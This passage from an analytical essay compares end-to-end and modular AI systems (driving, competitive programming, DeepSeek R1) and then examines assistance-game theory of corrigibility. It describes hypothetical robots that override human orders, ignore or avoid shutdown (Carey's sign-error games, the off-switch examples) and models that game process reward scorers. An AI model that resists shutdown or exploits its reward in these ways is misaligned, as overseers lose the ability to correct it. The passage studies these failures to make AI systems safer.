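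The end-to-end alternative dates back to at least 1989, when ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units, converted a 30 × 32 camera image and an 8 × 32 laser image directly into a steering direction (Kapse). Today's versions are much bigger. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) estimated that 30 seconds of input to Tesla's network comes to about two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration commands.

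### Tesla's reasons for one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company used to build explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. It gave them up mainly because engineers couldn't write down what people want from a driver. In one of his examples, the car can avoid a large puddle only by entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea, but the road ahead is visibly empty. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the lane, then do the same for every other trade-off on the road. In another clip, the car waits for the last of some chickens to cross. In a third, it backs up and drives around geese that don't intend to move.

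He gave two further reasons. The interface between perception and planning is hard to define and can discard critical information, including uncertainty. A single network also takes a predictable time to run, while a program with many branches may respond late. In a post quoted at length in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy adds the bitter lesson as a reason and places end-to-end driving on "the correct side of scaling".

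The puddle example is a good argument against hand-written content, but not against modules. A planner could learn the same trade-off from human driving while still receiving a list of objects from a separate perception module. The complaint about lost information applies to the module boundary, because the list might not include how deep a puddle looks.

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes the same post's claim that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with human values. That claim is too strong because, as in Shah's argument, a network can match its training examples for the wrong reasons. The blogger qwagrox describes a standard case in which a network learns to brake whenever the car in front shows its brake lights, although the drivers in the data were braking for a red light further ahead.

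Elluswamy responded to worries about debugging by saying that engineers can prompt the same network for other outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space, the state of the traffic lights, or an explanation in plain language. He said these outputs help engineers interpret the network and give some guarantees about safety, but that in the end only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is "auxiliary". An auxiliary output can be readable and still fail the dependence test. In the brake-light case, the network might output the correct state of every traffic light while its braking depended on the car in front, and an engineer who checked those outputs would find nothing wrong.

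When there is time, the network can also write out its reasoning before it acts, so that the reasoning can influence the action. The camera images can still influence the action without going through the written reasoning.

### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo has moved a long way in the same direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collections of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and recommends fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant.

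Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three large parts. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. During training, error signals travel back from the decoder through the other two parts, so all three learn together. "End-to-end" in this sense describes how engineers train a system, which can still have modules. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov made this point in an interview reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

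Two kinds of information pass between the parts of Waymo's model. One is learned vectors, whose content training determines. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs. The other is a compact set of structured outputs that people can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says it keeps these outputs because they let the car check its decisions while driving, make large-scale simulation efficient and physically correct, and provide training feedback that engineers can verify. Engineers can also test the encoder alone by comparing its list of objects with what was in the scene.

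People can read the structured outputs, but the learned vectors can carry information that bypasses them. If someone deleted a cyclist from the list of objects, the car might still brake for her because the vectors could carry the same information. This redundancy helps protect the cyclist, but it also means that an auditor reading the list gets an incomplete account of why the car acts as it does.

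Waymo adds a separate layer at the end that checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Bypasses do less harm here, because a decision has to become a path before the car can carry it out, whichever route the information took. But Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so the layer isn't easy to inspect just because it is separate. If it also relies on the encoder's objects, it and the model could miss the same cyclist.

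It is hard to tell from outside how much the readable parts contribute. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Neither that interview nor Waymo's post gives results from the systems Waymo tried. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor Waymo, which has a head start. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate their differences. Wayve, a British company that advertises a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram, and Waymo could remove its fast encoder if it stopped being useful.

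### What the crash records can settle

Waymo has by far the longer driverless record. Its safety data page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it estimates human drivers would have over the same distance. The best outside check is a study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The study found a smaller but still large advantage, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

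Tesla's driverless record is short, and the figures come from Tesla. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports what the company told investors in July. *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an AutoGuide article produced partly with AI, gives a later total from Tesla's October safety report.

| Fleet | Driverless miles | Who measured | Result |
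|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Waymo, from its reports to the US road-safety regulator | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers |
| Waymo | About 50 million | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers |
| Tesla | 380,000 | Tesla | No "notable" incidents |
| Tesla | 3.11 million | Tesla | No injuries |

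The $3/n$ rule from the discussion of regulation gives an upper limit on the event rate when no events have been recorded. For 380,000 miles the limit is 7.9 events per million miles, about twice the human rate in the table, so even if "notable" had meant "any injury", Tesla's July figure couldn't have shown that its cars were safer than human drivers. For 3.11 million miles the limit is 0.96. Taken at face value, this is well below the human rate, but Tesla's rate could still be higher or lower than Waymo's 0.67.

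It shouldn't be taken at face value, though, because the cars face different conditions. AutoGuide reports that Tesla keeps its commercial robotaxis on slow streets within a limited area, and that the median speed just before a crash was 1 mph in the 43 reports on file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Dividing those 43 reports by the 3.11 million miles wouldn't give a valid crash rate either, because some of the reports involve cars with a safety monitor on board and the mileage excludes such trips.

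Fault is also hard to determine. NHTSA lets companies withhold crash descriptions as confidential business information, so Tesla can report a crash without saying how it happened (Fortune, 2026).

Waymo's comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. Waymo must report even minor contact, while many crashes by human drivers never reach the police. It therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

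Raw crash counts can overstate the risk of driverless cars. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the fleet had also grown. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

Tesla has far more data on cars with a person behind the wheel. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares the supervised system with manually driven Teslas, so it measures how safe the software and an attentive driver are together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of supervised miles in about a year. City streets are harder to drive than highways, so this shift could raise the crash rate even if the software hadn't changed.

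Even perfect crash statistics wouldn't isolate the effect of readable components, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and many more years of driverless experience than Tesla's, which rely on cameras. But Waymo's record does show that a largely learned system can keep structured outputs and an independent check and still lead its industry. So far, that is evidence against any version of the bitter lesson in which all such structure makes a system uncompetitive.

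### Hand-designed strategies in competitive programming

Programming contests offer a cleaner comparison, because an automatic judge scores every entry and the two systems discussed here came from the same laboratory. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, which used a hand-designed strategy, with o3, a later model that did not. Both are language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

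OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where contestants solve six problems worth 100 points each and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs, and the surrounding code ran the candidates on them and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring procedure then ranked the candidates, penalizing those that failed tests, and a fixed schedule determined which to submit, starting with the hardest subtasks.

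The strategy helped a lot. OpenAI's 2024 announcement *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that choosing the 50 submissions at random would have earned 156 points on average, compared with the 213 that o1-ioi scored. Then o3 did much better with much less:

| System | Submissions per problem | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
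| o1-ioi, limit relaxed | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. On Codeforces, a programming contest website with chess-style ratings, the strategy raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214, and o3 reached 2724 without it.

The comparison doesn't show that removing the strategy helped. o3 had also received more reinforcement learning, and the same strategy might have raised its score further. OpenAI also still used a rule outside the model to select programs. It generated 1,024 programs per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. But this simple rule replaced an elaborate procedure, and nobody had to divide the problems into subtasks.

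When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both, and compared the outputs. It learned to do this through training, whereas people had written a similar check into the code around o1-ioi. An auditor with access to that code could read the loop and see that it tested candidates every time. o3 may not test its work every time, and the only way to find out how often it does is to observe it.

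### What DeepSeek gave up

Developers of reasoning models have tried to build the structure of an argument into them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two failed attempts by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose language model R1 works through mathematics and programming problems in writing.

DeepSeek first tried a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle, these scores help the model being trained learn where it went wrong, and an auditor could read them too. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and labelling by hand didn't scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer. For instance, if a scorer tends to favour tidy algebra, a model can raise its reward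 by adding tidy algebra that doesn't help solve the problem. Retraining the scorer to stop this took more computation and complicated training.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaZero. It had the model divide its answers into parts and search over them, guided by a value network that estimated how promising each partial answer was. The first obstacle was that text has far more possible sequences than chess. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives about 43,000 possible sequences of three moves. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, which gives about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train, and a poor one misdirected the search.

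Only reinforcement learning with very simple rewards remained. A program checked the final answer for mathematics and ran tests for code. A second reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated markers. With this training, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

These negative results are only suggestive. The report describes both attempts in a few paragraphs, without scores, and DeepSeek warns that its failures don't mean the methods can't work. DeepSeek found that a process reward model was good at picking the best of several finished answers and that tree search could improve a model's answers during use, but neither helped enough in training to justify the resources it required.

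R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language and kept it, even though it slightly lowered performance, because people prefer text they can follow. This reward targeted only readability and did not require the model's answer to depend on the written reasoning.

### The code around GPT-6 Astra

The code around a model can still matter as models improve, although these cases might suggest otherwise. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported results for OpenAI's new model on ARC-AGI-3, its set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the code that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, which decide what stays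 in the text the model reads during a long task. Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the code around the model.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models, which is sensible because the harness behind the 99.9% score relies on features that one company designed. But 99.9% may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what a product can do, because customers use models with such a harness around them.

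This code could be an inspectable component, since it is a program. If OpenAI let an auditor read it, she could see which information it keeps, and the difference in scores is strong evidence that Astra's decisions depend on it. The harness also controls what the model receives, so the model may have little opportunity to bypass it within a single game. The effects of editing are less certain. She could remove a stored observation and see whether the next move changed, but to predict the change she would have to understand the network that reads it.

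None of this reveals a belief about goals. A memory policy determines whether an assistant still has access to what the user said an hour ago, but the assistant may still misread it. If the model writes its own summaries of earlier events, as it does in many such systems, the text in memory is subject to the same doubts as messages between language models. The harness is a real component with a large effect on performance, but it isn't one of the four components that the off-switch result refers to.

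### Content, interfaces and checks

Hand-written content did worst. Tesla and Waymo both replaced most of their hand-built driving rules, o3 overtook o1-ioi without using o1-ioi's elaborate selection strategy, and DeepSeek couldn't settle on a definition of a reasoning step. This is what the bitter lesson predicts, and it happened within a few years.

Interfaces had more mixed results, surviving where they stopped being the only channel. Waymo uses learned vectors alongside its list of objects, Tesla's readouts are optional, and R1's written reasoning doesn't limit what the network computes internally. Each system keeps something readable with little loss of performance because other information can bypass it. Concept-bottleneck models with unlabelled units made the same trade-off. The ARC-AGI-3 result is the exception because a channel the model can't avoid made a large difference there,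 but that channel carries raw history rather than a belief.

Of the explicit components, those that check results did best. Waymo's validation layer, the contest judge and DeepSeek's answer checker all remained while the systems they checked became more opaque. A check doesn't need to represent how the system reached its decision, so it can stay fixed while the rest of the system scales. In programming and mathematics, checks also supplied the signal that made scaling work.

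Assistants can adopt these explicit checks only in part. A check can detect that a planned path hits a cyclist, that a program fails a test or that an answer is wrong without knowing anything about the user, but it can't detect that she didn't want soup. A developer could add a check that blocks any attempt to disable the off switch, and it might work well. But the assistant would then leave the switch alone because of a rule, not because of the uncertainty in the off-switch theorem. That uncertainty depends on a prior and a hypothesis space, which are the kind of content that engineers of driving, programming and reasoning systems stopped writing by hand.

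## Priors and hypothesis spaces

An assistant has a reason to defer to a person only if its prior gives meaningful probability to at least one goal under which the proposed action is harmful. Otherwise, it expects to gain nothing from letting her veto the action. Its hypothesis space must also include her true goal, or something close to it. If it doesn't, the assistant will treat her objections as evidence for some other goal.

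An assistant can be very uncertain and still fail both conditions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. This AI might readily ask people about colours, but it couldn't use an objection to the paperclips themselves.

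One defence of assistance games is that a very capable assistant would have time to keep asking questions. If it had a billion years to improve the universe, spending a thousand of them on one question would use only a millionth of its time, so the question would be worth asking if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. The arithmetic is right, but the assistant has to estimate that chance from its own prior. If it considers only which colour of paperclips people want, it will calculate that asking whether they want paperclips at all has no value.

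### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the person's actions given that goal. A goal with a prior of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the person does.

Imagine that someone asks an assistant to clean up a project folder, and it prepares to delete the old drafts. She wants to keep them, so she presses "stop" each time it starts. In the assistant's human model, a person who wants the drafts deleted presses "stop" by accident 1% of the time, and a person who wants them kept presses it 99% of the time. If the presses are independent, the assistant's belief that she wants to keep the drafts changes like this:

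| Prior | After 1 press | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller delays the right conclusion by only one or two presses, but if the prior is zero, no number of presses is enough. Even a delay that short may be too long if the assistant deletes the drafts after the first press, so the size of a small prior matters most when mistakes are irreversible.

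Evidence can also make an assistant confident in the wrong goal. Suppose it considers only two goals: she wants the old drafts deleted (90%), or she wants everything except the final version deleted (10%). In its human model, the chance of an accidental press is 1% under the first goal and 2% under the second, perhaps because a bigger clean-up involves more clicking. Each press doubles the odds of the second goal. After ten presses, the assistant is 99% sure that she wants even more files deleted.

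Ten accidental presses in a row are very unlikely under either goal, which should suggest that something is wrong with the list of goals. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. It rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so the resulting belief doesn't reflect how badly all of them predicted her behaviour.

### Models that keep only one guess

A learned model can rule out goals that no one assigned zero probability if it outputs only its best estimate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this in a version of the off-switch game where the robot has to learn the human's tastes. The human sends the robot comparisons, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses them to estimate how much she would like any amount of butter. It can then cook a new recipe at once, stick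 with her old one, or propose the new recipe and let her decide.

They prove that if the human sometimes chooses wrongly and the robot has no uncertainty about her tastes, deferring is never its best choice. The assistant that was certain of +10 in the earlier off-switch example bypassed the human for the same reason. A robot that keeps only an average can also act as if it were certain. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance that the new recipe is better by 5 and a 40% chance that it is worse by 5, and she picks the wrong recipe 20% of the time. Cooking the new recipe at once yields an average improvement of 1, while deferring yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 2, so the robot should ask. If it kept only the average of 1, it would expect 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from deferring and wouldn't ask.

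Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. They compared a robot that kept only the most probable estimate, which never deferred, with three that kept a range of possible tastes, calculated with different degrees of accuracy. Those three differed fairly little, so a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none. If communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

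Benavoli and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't estimate a person's preferences with a model that gives no measure of uncertainty, such as a neural network. This is good advice about models that output only a single estimate. But many neural networks output probabilities, as the goal head in AssistanceZero does, though those probabilities may be inaccurate. The theory also assumes that both players know the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in real applications.

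### Carey's sign error

A correct prior isn't enough if the assistant misunderstands what its candidate goals imply. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a series of small games to show this. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In his first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot correctly gives each value of $\theta$ a probability of one half. But in 10% of games, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54.

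Take a game in which $\theta$ is 1 and the robot has the faulty formula:

1. The human orders the safe action. A working robot would infer that $\theta$ is 1 and obey.
2. According to the faulty formula, the risky action is best for both values of $\theta$, so the robot concludes that the human made a mistake. Its human model says she makes such mistakes equally often for both values, so its belief stays at 50–50.
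3. It expects the risky action to be worth (2 + 54)/2 = 28 and starts on it.
4. In a second version of the game, the human can now order a shutdown, worth 0. The robot treats this order as a mistake too, and she loses 50.

This happens in 5% of games, and the resulting losses average 2.5 per game across all games. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Even if she always gives the right order, her payoff averages −1.05 per game across the four combinations of $\theta$ and formula. If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action every time and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. Her payoff is then 1 in the 90% of games where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

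The proofs about deference don't cover the faulty robot because they assume that the robot has the correct belief about $\theta$ after seeing the human's orders. Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same problem with trivial changes to the games. He invented his numbers, so they can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail, but the robot's reason for ignoring the human doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

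Hard-coding obedience also fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. In another of Carey's games, the faulty robot avoids that situation because it expects the human to occasionally order a shutdown by mistake. A large reward for shutting down removes the robot's reason to avoid it, but then even a working robot has an incentive to shut itself down, and the human gains nothing.

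A subtler fix gives the robot a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if a detour to disable the button would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the detour if that would slightly increase its reward, for example because it can reuse the button's parts. Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on a small verified module instead of on an error-free prior and reward function.

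An auditor could have caught Carey's sign error by calculating the value of the risky action under each of the two candidates. The values are 2 and 54. Both are positive, so the robot has no reason to accept a veto. She would have missed the error if she had looked only at the prior, because it gives each candidate 50%, which makes the robot look properly uncertain.

### Missing and extra features

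A bug like Carey's can remove the candidate that matters, but designers can also fail to include it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot's hypothesis space leaves out something the human cares about.

In this model, a human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Every action has a list of features, $\phi(a)$, such as how fast or how noisy it is. A goal is a list of weights, $\theta$, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta^T\phi(a)$. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

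Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much more reward it gets on average than it would by following every order. A robot with a correct model never does worse than a blindly obedient one, and it does better if the human makes mistakes. It has to disobey sometimes to get this advantage, so disobedience alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the robot's prior gives the true reward weights a probability above zero, its estimate converges on them as orders accumulate.

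Milli and colleagues prove that the robot will follow an order only if some set of weights in its hypothesis space makes that action the best one. Imagine a delivery robot with ten possible routes, whose only feature is speed. A positive weight makes the fastest route the best and a negative weight makes the slowest the best, but no weight favors a route in between, so the robot can follow only two of the ten possible orders. If a customer orders the fourth-fastest route because it avoids a school, the robot will never take it, however often she repeats the order. If designers add a feature for passing a school, some weights will make her route the best.

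Simulations with ten actions and ten randomly generated features gave the same pattern. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct list, and their advantage still reached the maximum in the long run. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

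The robots in these simulations ignored the prior and chose the weights that made the human's orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot in this family would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot will too. This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that uses a prior, because a bad prior can outweigh the order even if the prior doesn't rule out any weights.

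### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues use this property to test for missing features. The robot begins by obeying every order for a fixed number of rounds, $B$. For each order $o_i$, it asks whether it would have chosen that action if it had seen only that order. Its score is

$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_a \hat\theta_i^T \phi_i(a) = o_i\right],$$

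where $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate from order $i$ alone and the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. If the score is close to 1, the robot starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise, it assumes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Suppose the customer orders one of the middle routes in six of the first ten rounds. The delivery robot scores 0.4 and keeps following her orders, although it still doesn't know why she wants those routes.

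With ten rounds of obedience, this method improved the results of robots whose feature lists were incomplete and did no lasting harm to robots with complete lists. It tracks how badly all the candidate hypotheses explain what the person did, which Bayes' rule discards.

Adding features makes the robot more obedient, but it also makes this test less able to detect a missing feature. With one feature, only two of ten routes can be the best. With nine features that vary independently, each of the ten routes is the best for some set of weights, so the robot can explain any order. If the customer cares about ten features and the robot has nine of them, it will get a perfect score and never discover the missing one. An assistant with many more possible actions than features would be easier to test.

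Carey describes another way a robot with a broken model can pass the test. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, and the robot predicts her choices perfectly but then performs the bad one forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore the order to do so. Adding goals to the hypothesis space wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the list of actions.

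### What an auditor can check

If the candidates and their weights are explicit, an auditor can look for a goal called "harm" and also calculate how much each candidate values each of a list of dangerous actions, which would catch Carey's sign error. She can also check whether the harmful candidate has enough weight to affect the decision. In the earlier example, with payoffs of +10 and −20 and a human who errs 20% of the time, the assistant bypassed the human if it gave the bad outcome less than a one-in-nine chance. An assistant that gave harm a probability of 5% would therefore still not wait for the human, and an auditor who checked only that harm was on the list would miss this.

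She can't read a goal that nobody listed. An obvious fix is to reserve some probability for "something else", but this candidate affects decisions only if someone says how bad the action would be under it. Suppose all the listed goals value an action at +10, and "something else" has a probability of 5% and values it at $-L$. With the same 20% error rate, the assistant waits for the human only if

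$$0.95 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times L \;>\; 0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times L,$$

which means that $L$ must be greater than 47.5. If designers choose a lower number, the assistant acts without waiting, and if they choose a very high one, it asks permission for everything. No evidence about the unknown goal can tell them which number is right. The number is still useful, because an auditor can read it and change it, but it is really a setting for how cautious the assistant should be.

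### Short lists, huge spaces and proposed intents

A short hand-written list is the easiest form to audit. With four recipes and fifty kitchen actions, an auditor can check all 200 combinations in an afternoon. She can also ask colleagues to suggest missing recipes. The list works well for a robot that makes only those recipes, but a general assistant would meet unlisted goals all the time.

At the other extreme, designers can include every goal they can describe. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that will learn its true reward function only after a delay. The agent's hypothesis space contains every function that assigns a number to each state of the world, so it includes every goal that depends only on states. A person who wants to cook dinner herself cares how the dinner was made, so the states would also have to record who cooked it.

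A hypothesis space that includes every possible goal needs a more informative prior. Ten yes-or-no facts about a kitchen give 1,024 states, and a goal is a list of 1,024 numbers, one for each state. If the prior treats these numbers as independent, an assistant that learns someone likes one state learns nothing about the others. Someone has to specify which states people tend to value similarly, and that requires much of the knowledge that a short list of goals would have contained. Planning with many possible goals is also hard. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2014 proof that choosing an assistant's best action when the user's goal is hidden from it is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

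AssistanceZero makes a huge space of goals manageable by predicting each part of the goal separately. An auditor can read its belief about the whole house as 11,000 numbers, one for each block type at each location. But these numbers leave out how the parts depend on each other. Suppose each of 20 roof blocks has a 50% chance of being stone and a 50% chance of being wood. The assistant may be certain that the whole roof is one material but not know which, or it may expect a random mixture. Asking about one block would settle all 20 in the first case, but only that block in the second. The 11,000 numbers are the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use them to tell how much the assistant would learn by asking.

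Every hypothesis in this space is also a house, so block probabilities cannot represent a person's wish to build the front wall herself. An auditor who checked each location would see that the hypotheses include stone, wood and air, but might not notice that they leave out the possibility that she wants to do the work herself.

REVOIR avoids this problem by using a few intents written in plain language, since a language model can write "she wants to build the front wall herself" as easily as anything else. The list is also easy to read, but the program creates a new one for each request, so an auditor can't approve it before deployment. The real prior is the language model's tendency to propose some intents over others, which is spread through its weights. If the model leaves an intent off the list, that intent has zero probability for that decision, even if the model would have rated it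 as likely when asked directly.

An auditor can still test this hidden prior from the outside. She could collect risky requests, have people write down what the user might object to, and count how often the model's list includes the objection. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 independent requests without an omission would show with 95% confidence that the model omits the objection on fewer than 1% of requests of that kind. But she would run the same sort of behavioural test on an end-to-end assistant, and it has the same weakness with unfamiliar requests. The explicit list helps mainly by showing afterwards whether the model made a mistake by never considering the right intent or by giving it too little weight.

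### Does factoring only move the problem?

In an online exchange with Rohin Shah about Russell's proposals, a critic argued that 99% of the problem lies in the rule for updating beliefs about what is valuable. The critic said that assistance games move the problem "into a tiny box", where it is ignored, without making it much smaller.

The formula for the belief update doesn't specify which goals a person might have, how likely each one is, or what she would do if she had it. Someone must decide these before an assistant can use the formula. Two assistants with different assumptions could both apply it perfectly and reach opposite conclusions about why she pressed "stop".

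Shah agreed with most of this but didn't think it was a reason to dismiss the approach. He compared assistance games to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to its fuel. He argued that someone who wanted to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the equation, even if 99% of the work remained. Richard Ngo, who designed an introductory course on AI safety, replied that the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, while assistance games account for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of alignment. Oliver Habryka listed other ideas that he thought reduced the problem more, including instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek similar things, such as resources. Shah ranked assistance games above almost everything on that list, but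 he also thought there was about a 50% chance that serious work on them would end with one of the known objections proving fatal.

Nobody can measure these percentages, so a more useful question is what engineers can do once they know where the problem is. In Carey's game, separating the candidates from the rest of the robot exposes the sign error in two calculations. In the model by Milli and colleagues, the same separation lets the robot detect that none of its candidates explains the orders it receives. An end-to-end assistant might make either mistake, and an auditor would have no list of candidates to check. Shah's reply is therefore convincing for small hypothesis spaces, because locating the problem leads directly to tests people can run.

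The reply is weaker for an assistant like REVOIR. Knowing that the difficulty lies in the language model's unwritten prior doesn't let an auditor read that prior. The critic's objection also applies to the assistant's human model, as well as to its prior and hypothesis space. Even with a complete list of goals and sensible weights, the assistant learns nothing when someone presses the stop button unless its human model specifies what the press means.

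## Models of the human

A person watches an assistant move files into a folder and says nothing. If the assistant assumes that people who object usually speak up, it will take her silence as approval. If it assumes that she has probably stopped watching, it will learn very little from her silence. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that she objects and assumes that people who don't object always stay silent. If it also assumes that one objector in ten stays silent, her silence lowers the chance that she objects to 9%. If it assumes that eight in ten do, the chance falls only to 44%.

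The one-in-ten and eight-in-ten figures are part of the human model. This model also determines how the assistant interprets a command or correction, and therefore how far it defers. In the off-switch game, the assistant waits for the human's decision only if it expects that decision to carry information. Watching the human can't show which human model is right, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess to a child may be playing badly or trying to lose.

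### Five numbers that decide whether the assistant waits

The original analysis of the off-switch game used a bell-curve belief and a particular formula for human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, needed neither. A person at the switch has only two options, so any mistake she makes is what someone with the opposite preferences would have chosen. They therefore treat her as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed, and prove that the assistant's best move depends on five statistics:

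- $p$, the probability that the action is good for her;
- $G$, the average gain if it is good;
- $L$, the average loss if it is bad;
- $r^+$, the probability that she decides correctly when the action is good;
- $r^-$, the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad.

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the assistant. The other two moves are worth

$$V_{\text{act}} = pG - (1-p)L, \qquad V_{\text{wait}} = p\,r^+G - (1-p)(1-r^-)L.$$

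(The theorem as printed has $r^-$ where the last term needs $1-r^-$, but the proof has the correct version.) Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting beats acting when

$$(1-p)\,r^-L \;>\; p\,(1-r^+)\,G.$$

The left side is the harm she would prevent, and the right side is the benefit she would block by mistake.

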